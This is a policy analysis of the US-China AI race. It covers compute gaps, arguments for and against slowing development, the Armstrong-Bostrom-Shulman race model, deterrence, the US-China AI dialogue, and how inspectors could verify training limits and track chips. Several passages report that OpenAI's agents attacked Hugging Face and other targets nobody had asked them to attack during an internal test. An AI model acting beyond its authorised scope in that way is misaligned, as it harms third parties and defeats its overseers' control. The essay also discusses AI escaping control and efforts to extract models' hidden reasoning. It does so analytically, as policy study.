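If AI systems begin doing much of the research themselves, a lead of a few months could become much larger. Dean expects AI to make research progress four times as fast in early 2027 and 50 times as fast by that summer. These numbers are speculative, and Dean says this part of the forecast depends on the scenario's rapid progress.

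Even the fourfold figure would widen the gap. Suppose a Chinese project is seven months behind when an American company's research speeds up fourfold, and the project gets the same boost only when it reaches the level the company had at that point. By the time it gets there, seven months later, the American company is ahead by 28 months of ordinary progress.

Compute would also matter more, because it would determine how many AI researchers a developer could run and how many of their ideas it could test. In Dean's forecast for late 2027, the leader uses 35% of its compute for experiments and only 6% to run the AI researchers. Running more of them would achieve little without more chips for their experiments. A Chinese pool with 60% of the leader's compute could therefore run only about 60% as many experiments of the same size, and it would start later.

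Running AI systems as researchers is inference, which suits Chinese chips better than training does, but it still takes a lot of chips. The leading lab in Dean's scenario needs about as much memory bandwidth for this as 2 million H100s provide. Matching that bandwidth would take roughly 1.8 million Ascend 950DTs, more than five times as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

Faster research could help China if it mainly produced more efficient methods and those methods spread. A developer with half the compute could then quickly match the leader's older models, as Chinese developers do now. But American companies would have strong reasons to keep such methods secret, and Dean expects them to delay releasing their best models in order to use them for research. Chinese developers would then have less to copy when the gap was growing fastest.

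## Does China's compute strengthen or weaken the case for US-China cooperation on AI risk?

Because China is short of compute, American developers could probably slow down for a few months without China's agreement and still be ahead. If they slowed down for a year or two, Chinese developers would probably catch up before the slowdown ended. People who accept these estimates still draw opposite conclusions about cooperation, because they disagree about how valuable a lead in AI is and how Beijing would respond to American restraint.

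Much of the argument in late 2026 is about Amodei's (2026) call, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, for developers to improve their models more slowly, without halting training. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. He proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on pace, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

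### If China can keep up

If Chinese developers can soon match the leading American ones, American restraint alone will achieve little. If OpenAI and Anthropic decline to build a dangerous system, a Chinese company will build it some months later and cause the accident they wanted to prevent. Preventing that accident would require an agreement with China. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, wants a treaty that China also signs, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants much less than a halt, but he too writes that pacing AI development globally "will require cooperation with China", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

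This argument also assumes that Beijing would sign an agreement and keep it. PauseAI expects China to want a treaty if it reliably binds everyone else. The best reply is that negotiations could take years, while American companies can act now. They would also slow China somewhat by acting alone, since Chinese developers learn from American models.

Other people begin with the same belief about China and conclude that the United States must race. Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026) reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The investor Marc Andreessen has called a Chinese victory the greatest risk of AI. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, many American policymakers and think tanks see the contest as zero-sum. They think the first country to build something like AGI will win because it will use AI to gain a strategic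 advantage.

The case for racing therefore holds only if China is strong, a lead in AI brings lasting power, and a Chinese lead would be worse than the accidents that haste could cause. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks advocates of racing take most of this for granted. A country can have the best model and still trail in robotics, manufacturing or cyber defence. A lead matters militarily only if it holds up outside benchmarks, survives the other side's countermeasures and lasts beyond the next model release. Bauschard also notices an inconsistency in Amodei's essay. Amodei fears that AI will escape human control, but he assumes that China's AI will obey the Chinese government.

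If the United States rushed to build an AI system and it escaped control, being first would protect nobody. This is a strong objection to racing without safeguards, but safeguards weaken it. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the safety rules activists propose, other than a pause, would set the United States back perhaps 1% to 2% in the race, compared with a tenfold advantage in compute. If that is right, even someone who wants to race has little reason to oppose those rules.

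### If China is well behind

A large American lead also supports two opposite policies. One is for the United States to slow down alone, because it can afford to. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* makes the fullest case for this, using estimates from the Institute for Progress:

1. American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which should by itself put them about 13 months ahead.
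2. Distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months for China, which roughly explains the lag that researchers measure.
3. If American developers slow down, Chinese developers have fewer new models to learn from, so they slow down too.

ChinaTalk calls the advantage of following "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. Drafting includes distillation, copied methods, stolen secrets and training data that has become much cheaper. ChinaTalk estimates that without drafting, China would be 13 to 14 months behind.

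Giving up compute might also cost American companies less than one would expect. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if it is worth 13 months, each halving costs about three:

13 ÷ 4 ≈ 3.3 months

American laboratories that gave up half their compute would lose much of a seven-month lead, but not all of it. They could lose even less by delaying releases instead. If they kept developing at full speed but published each model six months later, Chinese developers would have older models to learn from, and the true gap might even grow. However, a release delay would not address dangers inside the companies, such as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

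The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows, especially when judged by China's ability to advance the frontier by itself. *America First* suggests that coordination among American laboratories might be enough to slow the frontier and keep the lead, but calls this speculation. It proposes measuring how much of each foreign model comes from the public capabilities of American ones. The main weakness in the case for America slowing alone is that nobody has measured this. The 6.5-month figure relies on a few pieces of evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments distilling R1.

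The other policy is to extend the lead first and bargain later. In its scenarios for AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic says the United States and its allies could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stop distillation and chip-control evasion. It adds that such a lead would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on AI safety. Amodei likewise wants democracies to keep as large a lead as possible so they have room to slow down.

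The first part of this plan may already be under way. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says its own testers now recover hidden reasoning less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. Both companies are judging their own defences, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them. Customers who use Claude to write software can still see its code and the tools it uses, and Chinese developers can train on those. Coding is also where these developers already seem to benefit most from American models.

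Even if the lead grows, the United States may never decide that it is large enough. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the country would have to be before it could slow down comfortably, and no one had a clear answer. She infers from the policies they favoured that the answer is "the larger, the better". This is the most serious objection to bargaining later, because a government that never names a sufficient lead can postpone the bargain indefinitely. Anthropic has taken some steps of its own without waiting for a larger lead.

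### A year or two against a lead of months

Amodei hopes that slowing down could allow "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. By most measurements, China is six to eight months behind. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's view that American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

A slowdown uses up the lead even if developers slow only slightly. Suppose American models are seven months ahead, American developers slow to half their usual pace, and Chinese developers continue at full speed. The lead then shrinks by half a month every month:

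7 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 14 months

The United States can't delay a dangerous capability by more than its lead over China, because after that a Chinese developer would get there first. Suppose American developers are seven months ahead and slow to half their usual pace, while Chinese developers progress at the usual American pace. China catches up after 14 months. American developers have made seven months' progress in that time, so the delay is seven months. If they slowed only to three-quarters of their usual pace, China would take 28 months to catch up, but the delay would still be seven months.

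The table shows how far ahead China would be if American developers delayed their work by one or two years and Chinese developers did not.

| Assumed American lead | Length (months) | China's lead after a 12-month delay | China's lead after a 24-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical measured lag | 6 to 8 | 4 to 6 months | 16 to 18 months |
| Amodei's range | 6 to 12 | 0 to 6 months | 12 to 18 months |
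| ChinaTalk, if China could not follow | 13 to 14 | none | 10 to 11 months |
| Anthropic's goal for 2028 | 12 to 24 | none | 0 to 12 months |

The ChinaTalk row is optimistic, because Chinese developers would keep what they have learned and could continue studying models that are already public. The first two rows probably exaggerate how far ahead China would get, because its developers would have nobody to follow once they took the lead. A one-year slowdown might therefore be possible without China, but it would be risky. A two-year slowdown would almost certainly require either a much larger US lead or Chinese restraint.

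Amodei accepts this limit. In November, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he aims to pursue coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he wants Washington to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off Chinese remote access to data centres, protect the parameters of American models, and act more firmly against distillation.

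The slowdowns Amodei has specified fit within the lead much more easily. Anthropic has delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, about a fifth of a seven-month lead. It also waits 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

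If such a wait delayed progress by its full length, the delays over three model generations would total six to nine months, or about the whole lead. The actual delay should be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models. It would grow as companies relied more on their newest model for research.

### A model of the race

The idea that a larger lead lets the leader be more careful has a mathematical version. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI:

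1. Each team has a certain capability, which it can't change.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so caution slows it down.
3. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and nobody else's AI matters after that.
4. The winner's safety level is also its chance of success. At a safety level of 0.4, the AI works with a probability of 40% and causes a disaster with a probability of 60%.
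5. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity". With enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and with enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who wins.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without tempting the second team to overtake it by being reckless. Call the leader's safety *s* and its lead in capability *d*. To win, the second team must reduce its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, so that is its chance of a good outcome. If it lets the leader win, the outcome is worth *s* × (1 − enmity) to it. Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as:

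s − d ≤ s × (1 − enmity)

s ≤ d ÷ enmity

The leader therefore chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, it chooses 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80%. Halving enmity to 0.5 would raise the safety level to 0.4, as would doubling the lead.

The next table uses the model's formulas to calculate the average risk of disaster, assuming that capabilities range from 0 to 1.

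| Teams | Enmity | Risk if no team knows any capabilities | Risk if all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity between them both raise the risk. So does more information about rivals, because a team that knows a rival is close has a reason to take chances. This complicates any agreement between rivals, which needs openness, though Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that agreements depend on.

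The formula explains why people who agree about China's compute can disagree about policy. Export controls may increase the American lead, but they may also increase enmity, and the leader's safety depends on the ratio of lead to enmity. If controls raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and enmity from 0.5 to 0.9, safety would fall from 0.40 to 0.33. If enmity rose only to 0.6, safety would increase to 0.50. Nobody has measured enmity between the two countries on such a scale, so we can't use the model to determine which case is closer to the truth.

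In the model, the leader's caution depends on the second team. For any leading American AI company, that team is currently another American company, and American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Weakening China would therefore do little to make the leader more careful while American companies are still racing one another. This supports Amodei's wish for coordination among companies in democracies, whatever China does.

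The model fits this race poorly in several other ways. It assumes the race ends with one winner, but several companies now have strong AI systems, and a developer in third place can still cause a disaster. It treats each team's capability as independent, although Chinese developers learn from American ones. It also assumes that all caution slows a team down, but some safety work, such as making an AI system follow instructions more reliably, also makes the system more useful.

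### Deterrence

Another proposal relies on threats instead of agreements. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI), describes a situation called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. If one country came close to building AI that could let it dominate the others, its rivals would have strong reasons to stop the project. They could spy on it, secretly sabotage its training runs, attack it openly with cyber weapons or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. That threat should deter every government from an all-out attempt at dominance. The three also want governments to keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and the United States to make more of its own chips.

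China's shortage of compute makes this strategy more attractive to Beijing, because it may be able to disrupt a project it can't match. US data centres such as Colossus 2 are also larger and more visible targets than a Chinese project spread over many existing data centres would be.

The plan to extend the American lead and bargain later risks provoking China. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became lasting. A two-year lead, which Anthropic sees as room for caution, could give Beijing a reason to act quickly.

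A government would find it hard to know when to sabotage a rival's AI project. No event as detectable as a missile launch marks the point when a project becomes a threat. Satellites can show how much power a data centre uses, but nothing about the model it is training. A government could easily strike too late, or start a war over a project that was years from success. The threat of sabotage might discourage an open bid for dominance, but it would do little to prevent accidents. It also works better if the two governments communicate, so that neither mistakes an ordinary training run for an attempt to dominate.

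### Export controls as leverage and as an obstacle

Supporters of export controls use "leverage" in two senses. One is that the controls preserve the American lead, which gives companies time to be careful. The other is that Washington could offer to relax the controls in exchange for Chinese restraint. The two conflict, because Washington can't offer to relax controls it insists on keeping. Amodei wants to keep the chip controls in place during negotiations, so he is relying on the American lead to get China to negotiate. thezvi reports that Amodei backs the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills on export controls.

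China wants some of what the United States restricts. It asked for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the 2025 trade talks and later blocked most H200s, so Beijing would probably value an offer of memory more than an offer of Nvidia's chips. But memory would also help Huawei more in the long run.

Chinese officials describe the controls as an obstacle. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, responded to Amodei's September essay by saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together. A senior security official accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere. The commerce ministry said the United States wanted to monopolize the AI industry. The Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered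 the Hardest Test*, said the proposal was an attempt to exclude China from the global governance of AI.

Amodei's critics outside China make a related point. *ai and nationalism are a deadly combination* accuses him of ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look like aggression to another and both end up less safe. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci thinks China is unlikely to negotiate after being called a "grave danger". He cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a shared threat. He would rather emphasise what both countries stand to lose, as in the Cold War talks on limiting strategic arms, which Amodei also mentions.

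These objections are partly right, but despite the harsh words and chip controls, the two governments agreed later in September to set up a hotline for AI incidents. Beijing seems able to discuss accidents while condemning the controls. Persuading it to limit the pace of development would probably be much harder, because an agreement that kept both countries where they are would keep China behind.

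China's shortage of compute gives Beijing a reason to accept an equal cap on the size of training runs but reject equal percentage cuts in total compute. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, for example, would be only twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 but about 100 times the pre-training compute of Meituan's LongCat-2.0. It would restrict American companies first and barely constrain Chinese ones for some time. If both countries instead cut their compute by the same percentage, the American advantage would stay the same.

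Some Chinese institutions share the concern about control. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, China's standards agency and internet regulator say AI needs monitoring because it may go beyond human control. In March 2024, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and other Chinese researchers met Western colleagues in Beijing and proposed "red lines" for AI. One was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, which is close to the speed limit that Amodei wants Congress to adopt. Scientists can't commit their governments, but their statement shows that people in both countries can agree on a particular danger without first settling who is ahead.

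### Dangers from weaker and open models

One argument for cooperation holds whichever country leads, because a model doesn't have to be the best in the world to cause serious harm. If a certain level of skill is enough to attack a hospital network or help someone make a biological weapon, developers behind the leader will reach it later. If Chinese developers trail by six to eight months, then in the first half of 2027 they would have models as capable as those behind the July attack on Hugging Face.

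Open-weight models, which include most of China's best, make the problem harder because users can remove their safeguards, and neither the developer nor any government can recall them once people have downloaded them. CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 was only four months behind in cyber skills suggests that dangerous abilities could spread soon after they first appear.

China Daily, a state newspaper, dismisses Amodei's slowdown as "a response to Chinese competition" but still argues that the US and China should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone". That could include sharing warnings about newly discovered dangers, testing models before publishing their parameters, or helping each other trace an attack. None of these would require either country to reveal its best methods or give up its lead.

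The best reply to the case for cooperation is that countries can protect themselves without an agreement. The American lead gives defenders several months to use the strongest models to find and fix weaknesses before open models can exploit them. This works reasonably well for software that a few large companies maintain, but much less well for old equipment in hospitals or factories. Biological weapons are harder still to defend against in a few months.

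Cooperation could also hurt China commercially. Giving away models has helped its companies win users abroad, and a rule against publishing the most capable ones would remove that advantage. Beijing might accept such a rule if it came to see open models as a danger to its own security, which is possible because criminals can use them in China too.

### Who gains from saying China is close?

Many of the people who say China has nearly caught up benefit if others believe it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement from January 2025 in which Alexandr Wang told Trump that America "must win the AI war". Wang then ran Scale AI, which sells data and services for building AI and gains when the government spends more on the race. Less than two months after the advertisement, Wang and his co-authors published their warning that a bid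 for dominance could provoke sabotage. Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, made his claim about a Chinese victory in an essay against safety regulation.

Nvidia gains for a different reason. If Chinese companies can succeed without its chips, the controls cost it sales and achieve little. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that China would win the AI race, and then said publicly that China was "nanoseconds" behind. But Huawei's output in 2026 is less than 4% of Nvidia's, which is far from parity in chips.

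Chinese state media have an interest in the same claim, because it makes the controls look useless. China Daily says the controls have evidently failed and points to DeepSeek's models and Kimi K3. But the heads of Alibaba and Tencent have said that a chip shortage is holding their companies back, and they have little reason to invent a weakness that worries their investors. Chinese officials also complain that American restrictions hinder innovation, which suggests the restrictions have some effect.

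Qian traces many exaggerated claims to a simpler mistake, treating Chinese plans as achievements and resources as capabilities. For example, Chinese and American laboratories pre-train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet, yet people assume from China's huge population and extensive surveillance that its developers have more training data. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, and much of what people write on Chinese apps is closed to outside developers.

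Anthropic benefits if China seems dangerous, because that helps it argue for controls on chips and distillation, which would weaken its cheaper competitors. It also has an interest in China seeming far behind, which supports the argument that American companies have room to slow down. China Daily accuses the American companies of using the slowdown to hold back China's advance and keep investors enthusiastic. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, says Amodei's rules would let the largest laboratories shut out smaller ones.

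Soon after DeepSeek released R1, Amodei said in the ChinaTalk interview *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition* that people were "way overreacting". He said DeepSeek had made real innovations but had followed the usual fall in costs, about fourfold a year, and was perhaps joining the small group of companies able to train leading models. He had commercial reasons to play down a competitor, but later measurements, which still show Chinese models some months behind, have mostly supported him.

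## What have the two governments agreed, and could limits on compute be checked?

The United States and China have agreed to discuss AI risks and to warn each other about serious incidents. They haven't agreed to limit training or the number of chips either country may use. Checking a limit on the largest training runs looks feasible if both governments admit inspectors. A low limit would be far harder to check, because estimates of smuggled chips alone in China differ by more than a million H100 equivalents.

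### What the two governments have agreed

In 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans must stay in control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*. Little further cooperation on AI followed until May 2026, when President Trump visited Beijing. On the flight home he said he and Xi had talked about guardrails for AI. When asked which ones, he answered "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). Days later the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue, South China Morning Post's *China and US hold dialogue AI governance Beijing confirms* (2026) reports.

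The first round of the dialogue took place in September, during trade talks led by the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to continue the dialogue, with another exchange by November.

The two governments describe this agreement in similar terms but name it differently. In *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the White House calls it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", as quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). The White House also claims in that document that both leaders agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with Trump's preferred term. The Chinese foreign ministry calls it the "China-US AI Dialogue", according to The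 Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

Neither name defines what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. A working channel could still be valuable. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into Chinese infrastructure, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the US government would need a quick and credible way to tell the Chinese government that it had not ordered an attack.

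Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account is more general. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls for coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. Neither side has explained how the military understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

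It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported that both governments had confirmed it for 27 November, and a column in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described it as forthcoming on 24 November. The leaders discussed AI at a summit on 19 November, but that meeting was not a session of the dialogue.

### Has compute been on the agenda?

The two governments have discussed chips as a trade dispute, but there is no public sign that they have discussed limiting compute for safety. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

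*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary previewing the November AI talks between China and the US, lists three topics: a shared way of grading AI risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a wider role for China and other countries in governing AI. The commentary, from 玉渊谭天, a social-media account run by China's state broadcaster, calls for the reporting rules to include deadlines and consequences for failing to report. These rules would require some verification, since a government could conceal an incident, but neither side would have to reveal how many chips it has.

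Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue, is better placed than earlier American negotiators to trade chip access for safety commitments, because his department helped direct the November rule on renting chips. The earlier teams came from the National Security Council and the State Department, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

So far, US policy has kept cooperation on safeguards separate from chip restrictions. The Commerce Department announced the rental rule on 16 November, three days before the summit, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. On 20 November Trump said that the countries could work together on safeguards but that restrictions on advanced chips would stay, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

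Trump also told Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). That position doesn't rule out a deal between two governments, but it would be hard to reconcile with an international inspection body. Chan, the Brookings China specialist, considers an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future.

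### How inspectors could check a training limit

The best-known early proposal is Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a language model that DeepMind described in 2022. Shavit asks how a government could show that it hasn't broken a rule on large training runs without handing over its models. The system has three parts:

1. Count the chips. Inspectors follow advanced chips from the factory to the data centre and check that each owner's declared inventory is complete.
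2. Record what they do. Firmware, the basic software built into a chip, occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model parameters in its memory. The fingerprint is a short number that changes if the parameters change but doesn't reveal them.
3. Check the records. The developer keeps the data, settings and intermediate versions from each training run. Inspectors repeat short stretches of the run and see whether the results match the fingerprints.

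Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip, because a large run uses so many of them. If they pick chips at random from a large inventory, their chance of finding at least one from a hidden run is:

chance = 1 − (1 − share of chips in the hidden run)^(number of chips checked)

If the run uses 1% of the declared chips, inspectors who check 300 have a 95% chance of finding it. If it uses 0.1%, they need to check about 3,000 for the same chance. Inspectors can only pick chips they know about, so the checks are unreliable if the inventory is incomplete.

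Later researchers have tried to make such a system less dependent on any single safeguard. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A government that secretly altered its chips' firmware would still have to fool the monitoring devices and keep its engineers quiet. Much of this technology has yet to be built or thoroughly tested.

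The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, published a full draft treaty in 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor runs above 10²² FLOP. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be kept at a declared, monitored site.

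The figure of 16 is consistent with the ban, because 16 H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The ban is so strict that no company could legally train a model similar to DeepSeek-V3 by the same method. That Chinese model, from 2024, used more than three times as much compute as the ban allows.

Each government can do some checking without the other's permission, using satellite images and customs records, but these give only a rough idea of which chips a site holds. Inspectors on site could remove most of that uncertainty by reading serial numbers and electricity meters.

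Power readings would be less useful for working out what the chips are doing. Pre-training draws fairly steady power for weeks, while the power used for inference rises and falls with user demand during the day. But reinforcement learning can look much like inference in these readings, so inspectors would need the training records as well.

### Location reports from Nvidia's chips

One part of this system is now in commercial use. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, software that helps verify a chip's identity and location. Qazinform's *Nvidia tightens global oversight of AI chips amid security concerns* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips so far. That is less than 2% of the 5.9 million chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026.

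The system relies on a digital certificate that Nvidia gives each chip when it is made. Software on the customer's server collects readings such as power use, temperature and network delay, which are signed with the certificate and sent to a checking service run by Nvidia, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026). The signature makes it hard for a smuggler to fake reports from a chip that is no longer there. The system doesn't use GPS and can't switch a chip off remotely, according to World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*.

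EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says network delay helps to show whether a chip is where it should be. A signal travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond. If a reply comes back in 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is no more than 1,000 km from the checking server. An operator can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it look closer.

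This is accurate enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or northern China if the checking server is nearby, but it is much less useful near a border. Moving a chip 30 km from Hong Kong to Shenzhen changes the round-trip time by only about 0.3 milliseconds, which ordinary network delays could hide.

If a chip stops reporting its location, the system raises an alarm but cannot show where the chip went. The system therefore works best with site visits, which Nvidia says it will continue. It can do little about chips already smuggled into China, because their owners have no reason to install the software. A location report also doesn't show whether a chip is training a model or answering customers' questions.

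Beijing would probably not accept Fleet Intelligence as the basis for a treaty, because Nvidia, an American company, built it to help customers satisfy American regulators. Chinese officials have already warned Nvidia against tracking features and "potential backdoors", according to Vietnam Star. A shared system would need hardware and software that engineers from both countries could examine.

### What the uncounted chips could do

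Epoch AI estimates that chips smuggled into China through 2025 amount to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e. At the upper end, it notes, smuggled chips would make up most of the AI compute in China. An agreement based only on legal sales and Chinese production would then miss more than half of that compute.

The gap between the two ends of the range is 1.31 million H100e. At 40% of peak 16-bit speed for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), chips with that much compute could perform:

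1,310,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP

Gathering all the smuggled chips would be difficult because they have been sold to many buyers. The table shows what smaller shares of them could do in the same time. The power column is based on the efficiency of Colossus 2, so it understates how much power the older chips would need.

| Share of the gap used in one run | H100e | Compute in 100 days (FLOP) | Comparison | Power |
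|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,310,000 | 4.5 × 10²⁷ | 9 times Grok 4 | 1,100 MW |
| One-tenth | 131,000 | 4.5 × 10²⁶ | 90% of Grok 4 | 110 MW |
| One-hundredth | 13,100 | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | 70% of GPT-5 | 11 MW |

Analysts would probably notice a new 1,100 MW site and might notice a 110 MW one. An 11 MW cluster would be easy to overlook in a country with dozens of large AI computing centres, yet in 100 days it could exceed MIRI's proposed limit 45-fold. To enforce a limit that low, inspectors would have to account for nearly every advanced chip in China.

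A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would be much easier to check. A developer would need about 293,000 H100e to reach it in 100 days, more than twice as many as at any known Chinese site. But Huawei's Horinger campus, with 81,000 H100e, could reach the limit in about a year at the same optimistic efficiency. Inspectors would therefore have to keep visiting existing sites and add up each model's compute over time.

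Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged in early December that some chips had been diverted to China, according to CafeF. Owners of smuggled chips will hesitate to declare them if doing so could bring American sanctions or lead prosecutors to their suppliers. An agreement would probably need an amnesty for declared chips, which would be awkward for Washington while it is prosecuting smugglers.

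### Counting domestic, rented and scattered chips

Chinese-made chips could be among the easiest to count in future, because so few factories can make them. Inspectors at SMIC, Huawei's plants, the memory makers and the packaging companies could track new chips from the start. They would need to count finished chips, not just wafers, because the share of working chips on each wafer varies so much.

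The chips already sold are a harder problem. They come from at least ten designers, and probably few have security features that an American inspector would trust. China could likewise distrust Nvidia's firmware. Separate monitoring devices that the two governments design together might suit both better than relying on each chipmaker.

Rented chips are easier to count than smuggled ones because they are in commercial data centres, many in countries that cooperate with Washington, and the operators have contracts and bills. BIS's new rule also makes suppliers find out more about who uses the chips. But an agreement would have to say whether a Chinese company's chips in Malaysia count towards China's total or Malaysia's. If each government assumed that the other was reporting them, neither total would include them.

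A company can also start or stop renting in a day, so inspectors would need records of the hours it used as well as a list of chips. BIS's limit for Chinese customers, about 758 H100s at one data centre, could support roughly 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days. That is far below a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP but well above MIRI's. A customer could also rent from several unconnected providers.

Spreading a training run over many sites makes it harder to find but less efficient. Inspectors could monitor the links between sites for the heavy traffic of pre-training, but reinforcement learning needs less communication. Each site's training records would therefore have to identify the model, so that inspectors could combine them. Otherwise, a developer could appear to stay under the limit by recording each part of the run as a separate small project.

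### Why the United States would need inspection too

Beijing has no reason to accept inspectors at data centers in Inner Mongolia if nobody can inspect American ones, such as those in Memphis. An arrangement that checked only China would look like another export control and leave most of the world's AI compute unchecked.

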